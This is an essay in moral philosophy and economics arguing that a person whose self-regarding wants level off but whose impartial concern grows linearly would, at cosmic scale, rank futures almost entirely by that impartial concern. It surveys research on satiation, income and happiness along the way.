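# Limited wants for oneself and unlimited concern for others in one agent

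## The question and the terms it needs

A person can want a limited amount for themselves while their concern for other people has no natural limit. Someone may already have enough money for any life they would like to lead, including a secure future for their children. Another million pounds would change almost nothing about how their own life goes, but it could do a good deal for strangers, and they still care about strangers. Bill Gates is in roughly this position. Rotary's *Q&A with Bill Gates* reports that in May 2025 he undertook to give away virtually all of his fortune within 20 years, through a foundation that had already given away more than $100 billion.

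Now suppose that such a person owned a galaxy. Housing and medical care would use up no noticeable part of it. They could leave it as a nature reserve, settle it with people who lead good lives, or fill it with copies of themselves or with minds quite unlike ours that have better experiences than any human has had. *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026), by Tom Davidson, William MacAskill and a co-author, Taylor, begins with a million people in this situation, each deciding what to do with a distant galaxy. It was published by Forethought, a research organisation that works on how the long-run future might go. The paper points out that the owners would never visit their galaxies, so most of what they could get from them is moral or ideological rather than personal.

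Some people might be content with almost any decent use of the galaxy, while others might think one use far better than the rest and want as much of it as the galaxy could hold. The question is which kind a fairly ordinary person would be after thinking the matter through, if they wanted a comfortable life most of all but also cared somewhat about strangers. There is an argument that this person would be hard to satisfy, however small their concern for strangers was. Stating the argument requires a few terms.

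### Whose good, and how much of it

A want is **self-regarding** if its object essentially involves the agent's own life, experience or possessions. Wanting one's back to stop hurting is an example. A want is **other-regarding** if it is about how things go for others, whether a few particular people or everyone. A father's hope that his daughter will be happy is other-regarding. **Impartial concern** is other-regarding concern that gives equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them. An example is wanting children not to die of malaria, no matter whose children they are.

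Both kinds of want can belong to one agent with one consistent set of preferences. A textbook case from CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* has Zoë deciding how to divide £200 between herself and her flatmate Yvonne. If Zoë is altruistic, more money for either of them raises her utility, and she will give up some of her own share to increase Yvonne's. Economists treat this exactly as they would treat a choice between two goods in a shop. (Zoë's concern is other-regarding without being impartial, since it is for Yvonne in particular.)

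The other distinction is about quantity. A want is **satiable** if a finite amount of resources meets it fully or almost fully, as with wanting a warm bedroom. It is **insatiable** if more resources can always meet it better, by an amount that does not shrink towards nothing. Wanting there to be as many happy lives as possible is insatiable. Some wants fall in between. If every tenfold increase in wealth meets a want better by the same amount, more wealth always helps, but each extra pound adds less than the one before and eventually adds almost nothing.

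Whether a want is satiable is a separate question from whether it is selfish. Joseph Raz held that the fundamental principles of morality and politics are themselves satiable, meaning that they can be completely fulfilled. "Nobody should go hungry" looks like a principle of this kind. Edward (2022), in *Can Raz consistently suppose that fundamental moral principles are satiable?*, argues that the claim does not fit with Raz's own approach to saving lives, but the position is at least intelligible. A self-regarding want can also grow without levelling off. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives the example of someone who wants 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000.

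Two further terms describe how value grows with resources, whoever's value it is. **Bounded value** cannot exceed some fixed maximum, however many resources go into producing it. Someone who thinks that one flourishing planet is already about as good as a universe could be has a bounded view. Value is **linear in resources** if twice the resources, equally well used, give twice the value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which values a population by adding up everyone's wellbeing, so two equally happy planets are worth twice as much as one. A bound makes a practical difference only if the available resources can bring someone near it. A person whose bound lies far beyond anything a civilisation could achieve will choose much like someone with a linear view.

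### A scale for futures

To ask whether a future would satisfy someone, we need a scale for how good it is by that person's values. *No Easy Eutopia* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) provides one. It assigns 0 to extinction, in which the human population falls to zero and nothing of moral value replaces it. It assigns 1 to a best feasible future, which is what humanity would achieve at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go.

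Gambles fix everything in between. Take some future F, and imagine a choice between getting F for certain and a lottery that yields the best feasible future with probability p and extinction otherwise. The value of F, written v(F), is the p at which the two options are equally good:

v(F) = p exactly when F for certain is as good as a p chance of the best feasible future and a 1 − p chance of extinction.

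If someone regards a future F as exactly as good as a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future, then F is worth 0.3 to them. An extension of the same method gives negative values to futures worse than extinction. A *mostly-great* future is one worth more than 0.5. A *near-best* future, which Moorhouse and MacAskill also call a eutopia, is one worth more than 0.9. Neither threshold has special significance, and going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

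The method assumes that a person can compare any two prospects, that their rankings are not circular, and that they satisfy two more technical conditions of standard expected utility theory, continuity and independence. *Convergence and Compromise* acknowledges that most people today may have no ranking of futures that meets these conditions. The scale is better thought of as measuring the ranking a person would arrive at if they worked one out.

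Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live at any one time, all wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War is gone, nature is restored, and there is very little suffering among animals or artificial minds. In one of their illustrations, this future has a value of 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. People with either view might describe life there in the same glowing terms, but the unbounded value is lower because it comes from a comparison with something enormously larger.

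Low numbers on this scale can therefore mislead. The *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best feasible one need not be barren or neutral, and that our own world with all the harm and pain removed might be such a future.

### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if few likely futures count as mostly great by its standards, and *easygoing* if many do. They judge what is likely on the assumption that humanity survives and that people try no harder than they do today to bring about the very best outcomes. Trying, in this sense, means wanting whatever is best and being willing to change course on finding out that it is something else. A person who would keep campaigning against poverty whatever they learned about ethics is not trying in this sense. A view is fussy if, given survival and the present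 low level of such effort, a future that is mostly great by its standards is very unlikely. They suggest a chance below 1 per cent as a rough threshold. Fussiness comes in degrees, so one view can be fussier than another without either being extreme.

Without the condition, "fussy" would describe the skill and determination of future people as much as the view itself. Very few arrangements of metal will fly, as Forethought observes, yet aeroplanes are everywhere because engineers set out to build them. Similarly, a fussy view implies that the future is unlikely to go well by its standards unless somebody steers it, not that the future will go badly.

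*Convergence and Compromise* also describes an easygoing person, who thinks that as long as they, their friends and their family live good lives, and the future is not abjectly bad, things are about as good as they can get. Many futures would meet that description, including many in which nobody thinks about what would be best. The claim that the target is narrow has already drawn replies. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) first addresses this claim, then defends markets and democratic institutions, adapted to new conditions, as the right means of managing the far future.

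### Preferences after reflection

Hardly anyone has a considered opinion about galaxies, and a person's first reaction to the question would reveal little about what they care about most. The argument is therefore about **idealized preferences**, meaning what an agent would prefer after gaining full information and reflecting in ways the agent endorses. How reflection would affect the balance between self and others is a separate and difficult question.

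Idealized preferences also explain how "fussy" and "easygoing", which are terms for moral views, can apply to a person. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) often writes of the "correct" moral view, but notes that a reader who does not believe in objective moral facts can usually substitute the preferences they would have after some ideal process of reflection. If we replace the moral view with a person's idealized preferences, including their self-regarding wants, we can ask whether that person as a whole is fussy or easygoing.

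### Why the size of the universe matters

The affectable universe, Moorhouse and MacAskill's term for the part that a civilisation starting from Earth could ever influence, contains about 20 billion galaxies and around 10²² stars. An equal division among the roughly eight billion people now alive would give each person two and a half galaxies, with more than a trillion stars. The person with a galaxy is a fanciful example, but even that person would have less than an equal share. Whether anyone will settle other stars is uncertain, although Moorhouse and MacAskill think it feasible and even likely if humanity survives.

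At the scale of a household budget, it is hard to tell a satiable want from an insatiable one, because another pound would help satisfy either. The difference becomes clear when resources are vast. Suppose that a single star system could meet every want a person has for their own life. The remaining trillion stars of their equal share would then do nothing more for those wants. If the same person also has a concern for others that is linear in resources, the first star gives that concern less than a trillionth of what the whole share could give it. On a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left every other galaxy without value would reach one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future.

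In the book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a more relaxed conclusion from the same abundance, that there is plenty to go around even if humanity wastes some of it. *Superintelligence 25*, a reading-group post on the book, replies that this holds under some plausible values but not others. Each individual may need only a limited amount, but someone who cares about the total across individuals can keep creating more of them until there is no longer plenty to go around.

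### The argument in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. **A person's wants for themselves level off.** Some finite amount of resources, tiny by cosmic standards, would meet them almost completely.
2. **The same person's impartial aims do not level off.** More resources, well used, always serve these aims better, and by an amount that does not shrink towards nothing.
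3. **At a large enough scale, the impartial aims therefore govern.** Once the person's own wants are close to fully met, almost every remaining difference between one use of resources and another is a difference to the impartial aims. Those aims settle what the person would do with nearly everything, even if they carry very little weight in the person's life today.
4. **So the person as a whole is fussy.** Impartial aims that grow in line with resources are hard to satisfy: a mostly-great future by their standard has to put most of the resources within reach to something close to the best use. If such aims govern the person's ranking of futures, that ranking is hard to satisfy too.

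Most of the material comes from Moorhouse and MacAskill, though they do not combine it in quite this form. *Convergence and Compromise* says that people with even a weak preference for promoting the good would, if rich enough, want to spend almost everything on it. It expresses the idea with quasilinear utility, which adds a levelling-off term for one's own goods to a linear term for altruistic ones. The paper uses this to ask whether future people would spend their wealth altruistically. The claim that linear aims are fussy comes from *No Easy Eutopia*, which is about moral views and largely leaves aside what people want for themselves. Combining the two gives a conclusion about all of a person's wants taken together, and it applies mostly to people nobody would think of as altruists. If all four steps hold, a man who gives 1 per cent of his income to strangers and spends the rest on his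 own household would rank the futures of the universe in almost the same order as someone who cared only about the strangers.

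## Which wants are about oneself and which are about others

The first two steps of the argument assume that we can separate what a person wants for themselves from what they want for others. Suppose a man wants a comfortable old age, his daughter's success, a monument to himself after his death, and the end of malaria. He wants the comfortable old age for himself and the end of malaria for others, at least if he lives where nobody catches it. His daughter's success and the monument are harder to classify, and the tests that philosophers and economists have proposed give different results for them.

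### Whose want it is and what it is a want for

All four wants count as self-interested if getting what one wants is enough to serve one's own interest. The man wants malaria to end, so its ending would serve his interest in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on egoism discusses this argument using the example of a soldier who dies throwing himself on a grenade to save others. The soldier did what he most wanted, so in one sense he served his own interest. But in that sense every intentional act is self-interested, and psychological egoism, the theory that people only ever pursue their own good, becomes trivially true, though its defenders meant it as a discovery about human motives. Moran (2025), in *Self-Love, Egoism, and the Distinctness of Persons*, accordingly treats egoism as a thesis about the possible objects of a person's desires.

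The economist Amartya Sen distinguished two ways other people's suffering can move us. If hearing about torture makes you sick, that is sympathy. If it leaves you feeling no worse off but you think it wrong and are ready to help stop it, that is commitment. Sen regarded sympathy as egoistic, because people who act on it are satisfying their own preferences. Schmidtz (2008) disagrees in *Reasons for Altruism*, arguing that everyone's preferences are their own, so whether a preference is egoistic depends on its content.

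Schmidtz seems to be right. We can check whether someone cares about a thing itself by asking whether a false belief, or forgetting about it, would satisfy them just as well. A commenter on *Where do selfish values come from?*, a post by the cryptographer Wei Dai, gives the example of caring how many ducks there are in a pond one cannot see. Someone who only wanted to believe that there were many could take a drug that made them believe it. If a man would be just as happy to forget about malaria, he wants peace of mind for himself, but if he would refuse to forget, he wants fewer children to die. Sen's distinction between sympathy and commitment is still useful, but it does not sort wants by whose good they aim at, since one person can want malaria to end out of sympathy and another out of commitment.

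### Wants that require the agent to exist

The philosopher Mark Overvold looked for a test because of a puzzle about self-sacrifice. *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (Heathwood 2011) discusses his example at length. A father wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college, but his only real asset is a large life insurance policy, so he kills himself and makes the death look like an accident. The sons go on to lead happy lives. The father has obviously made a sacrifice. Yet if a person's self-interest is whatever they most want when fully informed, he acted in his own interest, and so does anyone who knowingly gives something up for someone else.

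Overvold (1980), in *Self-interest and the Concept of Self-sacrifice*, proposed that a want bears on a person's self-interest only if the thing wanted could not be the case at a given time unless the person existed at that time. A man's want to be comfortable at eighty counts, because he has to be alive at eighty to be comfortable then. His wants for his daughter to succeed and for malaria to end do not count, because both could happen after he is dead. His want for a monument does not count either, because he will not exist when it goes up.

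Overvold wanted to know what makes a person better off, which makes it less odd to put a monument to oneself on the same side as the end of malaria. A man can want a monument purely for his own glory without its ever doing him any good. Richard Brandt, in the collection *The Limits of Utilitarianism* (1982), remarks that he feels no inclination to maximise "utility" in a sense in which events after a person's death can add to it.

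The condition also has a loophole, which Overvold discusses in a chapter of the same collection. A husband may want his present wife to be happy. If he were dead, she would be his widow, so what he wants, described that way, requires him to exist. Any want can be recast like this. Instead of wanting malaria to end, a man can want to be living in a world in which malaria has ended.

Overvold's repair is to imagine the man without any of his wants for things that could be true without him, and to ask what he would then choose. Without his wish that malaria end, he would probably stop caring whether he lives in a malaria-free world. If so, his want to live in one was never about him. If he wanted to be the one who ended malaria, he would still want that, and it counts towards his self-interest. One want can also have parts of both kinds. A father may want his daughter to do well for her own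 sake and also want to be the parent of somebody successful, and only the second part counts. Any pleasure he would take in her success also counts, since it would be his own experience.

Heathwood thinks this leaves out too much. If you most want your team to win tonight, and it does, then surely the evening went well for you in at least that respect. The same goes for wanting your children to succeed. He would count every want, and he explains the father's sacrifice by comparing how well each possible life satisfies the desires the father would have in it. The short life does much worse by this measure than the long one, even though the father prefers the short one.

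Derek Parfit's case of a stranger on a train, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), suggests the opposite conclusion. You meet a stranger, come to care a good deal about how things turn out for her, and never hear of her again. If she later does well, your want is fulfilled, but it is hard to believe that this makes your own life go better. Parfit took such cases to favour a theory that counts only desires about one's own life.

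The four-step argument depends on what each want is about, so it does not require settling the disagreement between Heathwood and Parfit over what is good for a person. A fan's wish that the team win is about the team, even if Heathwood is right that the win is good for the fan.

### Wants that need the word "I"

Bernard Williams pointed out in "Egoism and Altruism" (*Problems of the Self*, 1973) that we cannot state the content of some desires without "I" or a related word such as "my". (The "I" in "I want" does not count, since every want has one.) Examples are the desire that *I* be comfortable in old age and the desire that there be a monument to *me*, but not the desire that malaria end. This test groups the desire for a monument with the desire for a comfortable old age, as most people would expect.

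The father's want for his daughter to succeed is still hard to classify. He could say that he wants "my daughter" to succeed or that he wants Anna to succeed, and it is unclear whether the "my" is essential. If he learned that the hospital had sent him home with the wrong baby, he would presumably go on loving Anna. But he would not have cared about her more than about other children if he had not brought her up.

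C. D. Broad called this *self-referential altruism*. The father wants Anna's good for her own sake, so his concern is altruistic, but he cares about her especially because of her relation to him. People often care about their country in the same way. Broad thought ordinary morality is altruistic in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations* similarly describes common-sense morality as holding that we have special obligations to friends, family, colleagues and fellow citizens, beyond the natural duties we owe to everyone.

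### Personal, moral and core preferences

The economist John Harsanyi drew the line elsewhere, between a person's subjective or personal preferences and their ethical or moral ones, which concern the interests of society as a whole and rest on impartial criteria. His account of personal preferences, which Gauthier quotes, includes the interests of anyone "whose well-being is a matter of personal concern". The man's wish for his daughter's success is therefore personal, like his wish for a comfortable old age. Even his wish for an end to malaria is a moral preference only if his reasons are impartial, and it is personal if he wants it because malaria killed his brother.

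Harsanyi also proved a theorem connecting the two kinds. Suppose that moral preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, as personal preferences do. Suppose also that they favour one prospect over another whenever somebody personally prefers it and nobody personally prefers the other. Then moral preferences must amount to a weighted sum of everyone's personal utilities:

W = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ, with every weight aᵢ greater than zero.

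Gauthier accepts the proof but denies that moral preferences have to satisfy the same axioms as personal ones. The theorem also does not specify the weights, so it does not by itself imply impartial concern. Even equal weights would not make the sum fully impartial. Anna's success raises both her own utility and her father's, so it is counted twice, and a child with many devoted relatives counts for more than an orphan.

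More recently, Dziewulski and Woźny (2026), in *On pure altruism*, try to identify the self-interested part of a person from their choices. They model a parent whose decision affects both the parent and a descendant. The parent's *core preferences* are those that determine the parent's choice whenever the descendant is indifferent between the options. If Anna would be equally happy as a doctor or a lawyer and her father still hopes she becomes a lawyer, that hope is part of his core preferences. They define an altruist as someone who departs from these preferences only when they conflict with what the descendant wants.

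This method neatly sets aside other people's welfare, but the preferences that remain need not be about the agent. Someone might prefer that a distant galaxy stay wild even if nobody would be better or worse off. Dziewulski and Woźny call the core preferences egocentric, but that word does not fit a preference about a distant galaxy.

| The want | Must he exist at the time? | Does stating it take "I" or "my"? | Personal or moral, in Harsanyi's sense? |
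|---|---|---|---|
| A comfortable old age | Yes | Yes | Personal |
| His daughter's success | No | Arguably | Personal |
| A monument after his death | No | Yes | Personal |
| The end of malaria | No | No | Moral, if his reasons are impartial |

### The wants in between

Much of what people care about resembles the two middle rows. The epigraph of Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981) is the historian W. E. H. Lecky's account of how benevolence spreads from the family to a class, a nation, a coalition of nations, all humanity and finally animals. Until it reaches all humanity, this concern for others is not impartial. A soldier who dies for his country gives up his own interests as surely as Overvold's father does, but he may give no weight to the interests of enemy soldiers.

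Ideological wants are in between for a different reason. A believer might want the true faith to reach every inhabited planet, whether or not the inhabitants would be happier for it. The believer need not live to see this happen, and can state the want without using "I". But the want is still not impartial concern, because it does not depend on anybody's interests.

Someone who wants a galaxy full of copies of himself wants those lives to exist because they resemble his own, so the want refers to him. But he could die before the first copy woke up, and the copies' experiences would not be his in any ordinary sense. He might also want the copies to exist even if other people would enjoy the galaxy more.

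These wants are a problem for the four-step argument. Its first step covers wants for oneself and its second covers impartial aims, so neither covers a want for the glory of one's nation. If such a want levels off, it will matter as little at cosmic scale as the want for a comfortable old age, but if it keeps growing, it will compete with the impartial aims for nearly everything.

### Why "I" is hard to write into a utility function

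So far we have assumed that the man knows which person he is. A utility function is often a function of how the whole world goes, and the end of malaria is easy to express in that form, as a preference for worlds with fewer cases. "My comfort" is harder to express, because a complete description of the world lists billions of people without marking any of them as me.

Wei Dai's post asks how an agent could come to favour that one person, and considers three designs.

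1. **The agent values its own perceptions.** It needs no description of itself, because whatever reaches its senses is its own. AIXI, a theoretical model of an ideal learning agent, works in this way.
2. **The agent has a fixed utility function over worlds, with a detailed description of itself built in from the start.** Human beings cannot have begun like this, since nobody is born with such a description in their brain.
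3. **The agent's utility function changes as it learns.** It begins by caring about everyone, and with each observation it stops caring about anyone who has not observed the same thing.

Dai argues that agents of the first and third kinds would not endorse their own design. His example for the first kind is an egoist who is about to be copied. Afterwards, one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. Before the copying, the egoist hopes the chooser will give the other copy the two units. But the chooser will also be an egoist and will take the one unit for itself. So the original has a reason to turn itself into another kind of agent before it is copied.

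Some commenters on the post think the difficulty is overstated, because a brain need not contain a description of its owner if it can point to its owner. One compares this to a number in a computer's memory that gives the position of data in a file. The number would refer to something else on another machine, but it works on its own machine, even if the computer is moved to another room.

This account describes well how people manage from day to day, but it does not solve the problem of copying. Duplicating the computer leaves two identical numbers pointing to two different files, and before the duplication there was no fact about which file was the real one. Overvold's test and Williams's both depend on knowing who "he" is, so neither can determine whether a man who wants a billion copies of himself wants something for himself or for a billion other people.

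### Why selfish does not mean satiable

Wherever we draw the line between self and others, it cuts across the line between satiable and insatiable wants, and there are clear examples of all four combinations:

| | Satiable | Insatiable |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-regarding** | A comfortable old age | More years of bliss for oneself, each wanted as much as the last |
| **Other-regarding** | The end of malaria | As many happy lives as possible |

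## When wants for oneself level off

Nearly everyone has some wants, like a comfortable old age, that a finite amount of money can meet. The argument's first step makes the stronger claim that a person's wants for themselves, taken together, level off. Wants can level off in more than one way, and the differences matter once resources are vast.

### Three shapes

Let x be the money a woman has to spend on her own life, in millions of dollars. The simplest model of its value to her is a hard ceiling, min(x, T). Each dollar helps her as much as the one before until she has T million, and further dollars don't help her at all. A diabetic's want for insulin is roughly like this.

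A gentler shape is the curve 1 − e^(−x/c), which approaches 1 without reaching it. Each dollar helps a little less than the last, and each further c million dollars removes about 63 per cent of the remaining shortfall.

The logarithm, log₂ x, has no ceiling, but she has to double her money each time to get the same gain.

With T = 10 and c = 2, the three shapes give these values:

| Money | Hard ceiling, min(x, 10) | Asymptote, 1 − e^(−x/2) | Logarithm, log₂ x |
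|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 1 | 0.39 | 0 |
| $2 million | 2 | 0.63 | 1 |
| $10 million | 10 | 0.993 | 3.3 |
| $20 million | 10 | 0.99995 | 4.3 |
| $100 billion | 10 | just under 1 | 16.6 |

The columns use different units, so values can be compared only within a column. About $10 million fully satisfies a want with a hard ceiling and almost fully satisfies one with an asymptote, so both are satiable. No finite sum fully or almost fully satisfies a logarithmic want, but an extra dollar adds only a hundred-thousandth as much satisfaction at $100 billion as at $1 million.

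Going from one star to a trillion stars takes about 40 doublings. Someone with a logarithmic want for stars would therefore get half of the gain in value from the first million. Losing half of the trillion would take away only a fortieth of the gain. So a logarithmic want is not satiable, but it would carry little weight against a linear want for the same stars.

### One body and one lifetime

Wants for oneself tend to level off because a person's body, attention and lifespan are limited. A woman can sleep in only one bed at a time and eat perhaps three meals a day. She can pay attention to only a few things at once, so her second house stands empty while she enjoys the first. If she won $100 billion at thirty and lived to eighty, she would have to spend about $340,000 every waking hour to use it all, even if it earned no interest. She could spend that much on paintings, but she wouldn't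 have time to enjoy most of them.

All these limits hold for human beings as they are now. Someone who could live for a million years, or attend to a thousand things at once, would have much more use for money.

### How much money people say they want

Economics textbooks often state that human wants are unlimited. Bain and Bongiorno (2022), in *Evidence from 33 countries challenges the assumption of unlimited wants*, tested this by asking 7,860 people in 33 countries how much money they would want in their "absolutely ideal life". They had participants choose among hypothetical lotteries with equal chances of winning, because naming a sum might have made people think of the long hours or crimes it would take to get it, as Bain (2022) explains in *How much money do people want to achieve their ideal life?*. The prizes rose tenfold at each step, from $10,000 to $100 billion, which would have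 made the winner the richest person in the world. Anyone with unlimited wants should have chosen the top prize.

In every country only a minority chose the top prize of $100 billion, ranging from 8 per cent to 39 per cent in Indonesia. The share was below 20 per cent in the United Kingdom and less than a quarter across all the countries together. In 86 per cent of the countries, most people chose $10 million or less, and in India and Russia most chose $1 million or less. The top prize was generally more popular in countries with a stronger focus on the group and more acceptance of inequality. China was an exception, according to Bath Spa University's *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022), since few people there had unlimited wants even though it scores high on both. People who chose the top prize tended to be younger and live in cities, but a country's level of economic development made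 no difference.

The share of people with unlimited wants for themselves is probably smaller than the share who chose the top prize of $100 billion. A few of those who chose it may have wanted a finite sum that happened to be larger than $10 billion. Some probably had other people in mind. When asked what change they would make with the money, people who chose the top prize were more likely than the rest to say that they would help others. Yet they did not rank helping others any higher among their values, and they cared more about power and success.

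The majority's choices are puzzling in a different way, because the larger prize cost nothing extra and a winner could have given away whatever they did not need. Someone who needs only $10 million but has unlimited concern for strangers should take the $100 billion. Perhaps most people did not think of giving money away because the question was about their own ideal life. Others may have felt that so large a fortune would be a burden, or that nobody should have one. Their concern for strangers may also be limited, which would be a problem for the argument's second step. We cannot tell from the lottery choices alone which explanation is right.

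The prizes were hypothetical, and few people have a clear sense of the difference between $10 million and $10 billion. Even taken at face value, the answers depend on what money could buy at the time of the survey, which did not include an extra century of healthy life. The survey is fairly good evidence that a modest fortune would buy most people everything they want from the goods now on sale, but it is much weaker evidence about goods that do not exist yet.

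### Do new wants replace the old ones?

Some economists replied that evidence for insatiable wants already existed, citing work by Richard Easterlin. He had used an American survey, run from 1975 to 1991, that listed ten goods such as a second car and a vacation home. He concluded that as people's incomes rose, they kept wanting about two more of these goods than they had. If he is right, people may be able to satisfy each want and still never run out of new ones.

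Bain and Bongiorno (2024), in *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, reanalyzed the same survey and argued that Easterlin had relied on highly selective parts of it. In the full sample of 11,865 people, about a third had no unfulfilled wants, and people with higher incomes had fewer on average. These results came from a list of ten goods, which could not detect wants for anything else, so the researchers also looked at more general questions. Only about half of respondents said they wanted a lot of money.

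Bain has had trouble publishing the reanalysis. In *Is modern economics built on a lie?*, he says reviewers objected that overturning so basic a principle would take very strong evidence. He also quotes a journal editor who rejected the paper and remarked that hardly any economists believe in literal non-satiation anyway. This suggests that the textbooks' "unlimited wants" may be a simplification that few economists would defend as psychology.

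### Does happiness stop rising with income?

In a 2010 paper, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a Gallup survey of Americans. The survey asked yes-or-no questions about the previous day, such as whether the person had felt happy or worried for much of it. Average emotional wellbeing rose with household income up to about $75,000 a year and then flattened.

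Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, found no such plateau. At random moments, an app asked his 33,391 participants, all employed American adults, how they felt, and they answered on a continuous scale from "very bad" to "very good". Wellbeing rose linearly with the logarithm of income, and the slope was nearly identical above and below $80,000.

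Kahneman and Killingsworth then worked together to find out why their results differed, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, reanalysed the app data and found the plateau only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. Their happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and barely rose after that. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it rose faster above $100,000 than below. The Gallup data did not show this because most people with high incomes gave the happiest possible answers, so the answers distinguished miserable people from the rest but not happy people from very happy ones.

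The three researchers suggest that high income does little to relieve miseries such as heartbreak, bereavement and clinical depression. But even the smaller plateau is in doubt. Arslan (2024) points out in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated* that the researchers took the $100,000 threshold from the earlier study instead of estimating it. When Arslan let the data determine the shape of the curve, the evidence for any flattening was weak.

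More recently, Killingsworth compared ordinary earners with the very rich. He combined his American sample with two groups from older studies: millionaires from several countries and people on the Forbes list of the wealthiest Americans, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can money buy happiness for millionaires*. The wealthy groups' average life satisfaction was between 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale, according to BNN Bloomberg's *You can never have too much money, happiness researcher finds* (2024). People earning about $100,000 a year averaged 4.6, and those with the lowest incomes averaged just above 4.

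The size of this gap is uncertain. The Forbes group had only 49 people, as Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note in *The Happiness of Millionaires*, and they answered in the 1980s. Killingsworth says the comparison does not prove that money causes the difference. Satisfied people may be better at getting rich, for example.

### Why "still rising" does not mean "insatiable"

Killingsworth calls the new results evidence against satiation, the idea that happiness plateaus at some modest income. Happiness can keep rising even if further gains take much more money. In an interview for Nautilus' *Does more money make us happier*, he explained that the pattern is logarithmic, so a 10 per cent rise in income goes with the same rise in happiness at every income level. Going from $500,000 to $1 million is therefore associated with the same rise in happiness as going from $50,000 to $100,000, but it takes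 ten times as many dollars.

The gains are also small. In the app data, people with household incomes of $250,000 were only about five points happier, on a 100-point scale, than those with $15,000. If the same pattern continued, gaining another 25 points would require an income of about $320 billion a year.

The logarithmic rise could not continue forever, because the scale stops at 100. Over the range of incomes people actually have, a logarithmic curve can look much like one that levels off at a distant ceiling. The millionaires who rated their satisfaction at nearly 6 out of 7 had only a little more than one point left to gain.

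So neither the lottery choices nor the happiness data suggest that most people's wants for themselves grow in line with their resources, though the happiness data do make a hard ceiling at a middle-class income look unlikely. The happiness data are also limited because people can want things that wouldn't make them happier, such as the monument in the earlier example, which can't affect the man's mood after he dies.

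### Rank

Some of the happiness that comes with income may come from having more than other people. Yu and Chen (2016), in *Income and Well-Being*, studied 30,144 people in 162 Chinese counties. Higher absolute income and higher income relative to others both went with fewer negative emotions, but only relative income went with more positive emotion. If this is generally true, making everybody ten times richer would relieve some distress but bring little extra joy.

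John Maynard Keynes distinguished two classes of needs in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). We feel absolute needs whatever situation other people are in, while relative needs are for things that lift us above others. Keynes thought that growth might soon satisfy absolute needs enough that people would prefer to spend their energy on something else. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because the standard rises as everyone gets richer.

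Keynes predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and he imagined people working about fifteen hours a week. Living standards rose roughly as he expected, according to the Carnegie Council's *How Much is Enough?* (2012), but the normal working week fell only from about 50 hours to about 40. In *How Much is Enough?* (2009), Skidelsky argues that Keynes underestimated relative needs and the power of advertising to create new wants.

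A want for rank does not always require unlimited resources. A chess player's want to be world champion has a fixed limit, and owning a galaxy would not help meet it. A woman who wants to be richer than her neighbour is satisfied once she is a dollar ahead. But if the neighbour wants the same thing, each has a reason to get ahead of the other, and together they could use up any amount of resources. Forethought gives the example of someone who wants more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival has. Growth cannot settle such a contest, since doubling what both rivals have leaves their ranking unchanged.

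Keynes also anticipated part of the four-step argument. He expected it to remain reasonable to pursue wealth for others after it had stopped being reasonable to pursue it for oneself.

### Long lives, larger minds and many copies

Other exceptions arise if technology removes the limits of one body and one lifetime. The clearest case is someone who values each extra year of happy life as much as the one before. This want can never be fully satisfied, even though each extra year could take very little energy. An average American uses energy at a rate of about 10 kilowatts, and a trillion years at that rate would take about as much energy as the Sun gives off in a thousandth of a second. This person would still have a use for the rest of the Sun's energy, and then for the energy of other stars.

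Few people have a settled view on whether their trillionth year would be worth as much as their fortieth. Someone might think a person would eventually run out of new things to do, in which case even the want for more life would level off.

A larger mind would remove the limit on attention. Forethought expects that some people may enhance themselves biologically or move into digital form and then modify themselves further. A mind that could follow a thousand conversations at once could use more resources than ours can. But a person who wants to become such a mind may not want something for *themselves*, because if the change were great enough, they might regard the result as somebody else.

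It is also unclear whether wanting copies of oneself counts as wanting something for oneself. Either way, a man who values 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000 has a want that does not level off.

Some wants do not depend on the limits of body and mind. Forethought imagines people who want to own more and more galaxies, as a collector might, or who want ever more shrines to themselves. These wants can be fulfilled without anyone visiting the galaxies or shrines, so limited time and attention do not make them level off.

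One such want makes the first step false for the person who has it. Suppose a man has a hundred satiable wants for his own life and a very slight wish for more shrines that is linear in resources. The shrines hardly matter to him at a human scale, but at a cosmic scale they account for almost all the difference that further resources make to his own wants. The same reasoning is supposed to show that a small concern for strangers would dominate at that scale, and it applies equally well to a slight, vain wish like this one.

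### Would a million years of progress be enough?

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that superintelligent machines have arrived safely, bringing "cornucopian wealth" and making human labour obsolete. He opens his description of this future by asking what a greyhound would do with the mechanical lure if it caught it. A person who got everything they had been chasing might be content, or might start chasing something else.

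Commenters debated this possibility under *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement*, a post by the researcher Matthew Barnett (2023). Barnett predicted that if people learn to make AI systems do what they want, they will use them mainly to increase their own consumption. He argued that most people spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends, and that becoming much richer than their ancestors has not changed that.

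One commenter asked what selfish consumption would look like after, say, a million years of progress. The commenter expected that people would satisfy their selfish desires fairly easily once they were rich enough, and that most of the remaining resources would then go to "scalable" moral values, which can always use more. The commenter added that this might just be a failure of imagination.

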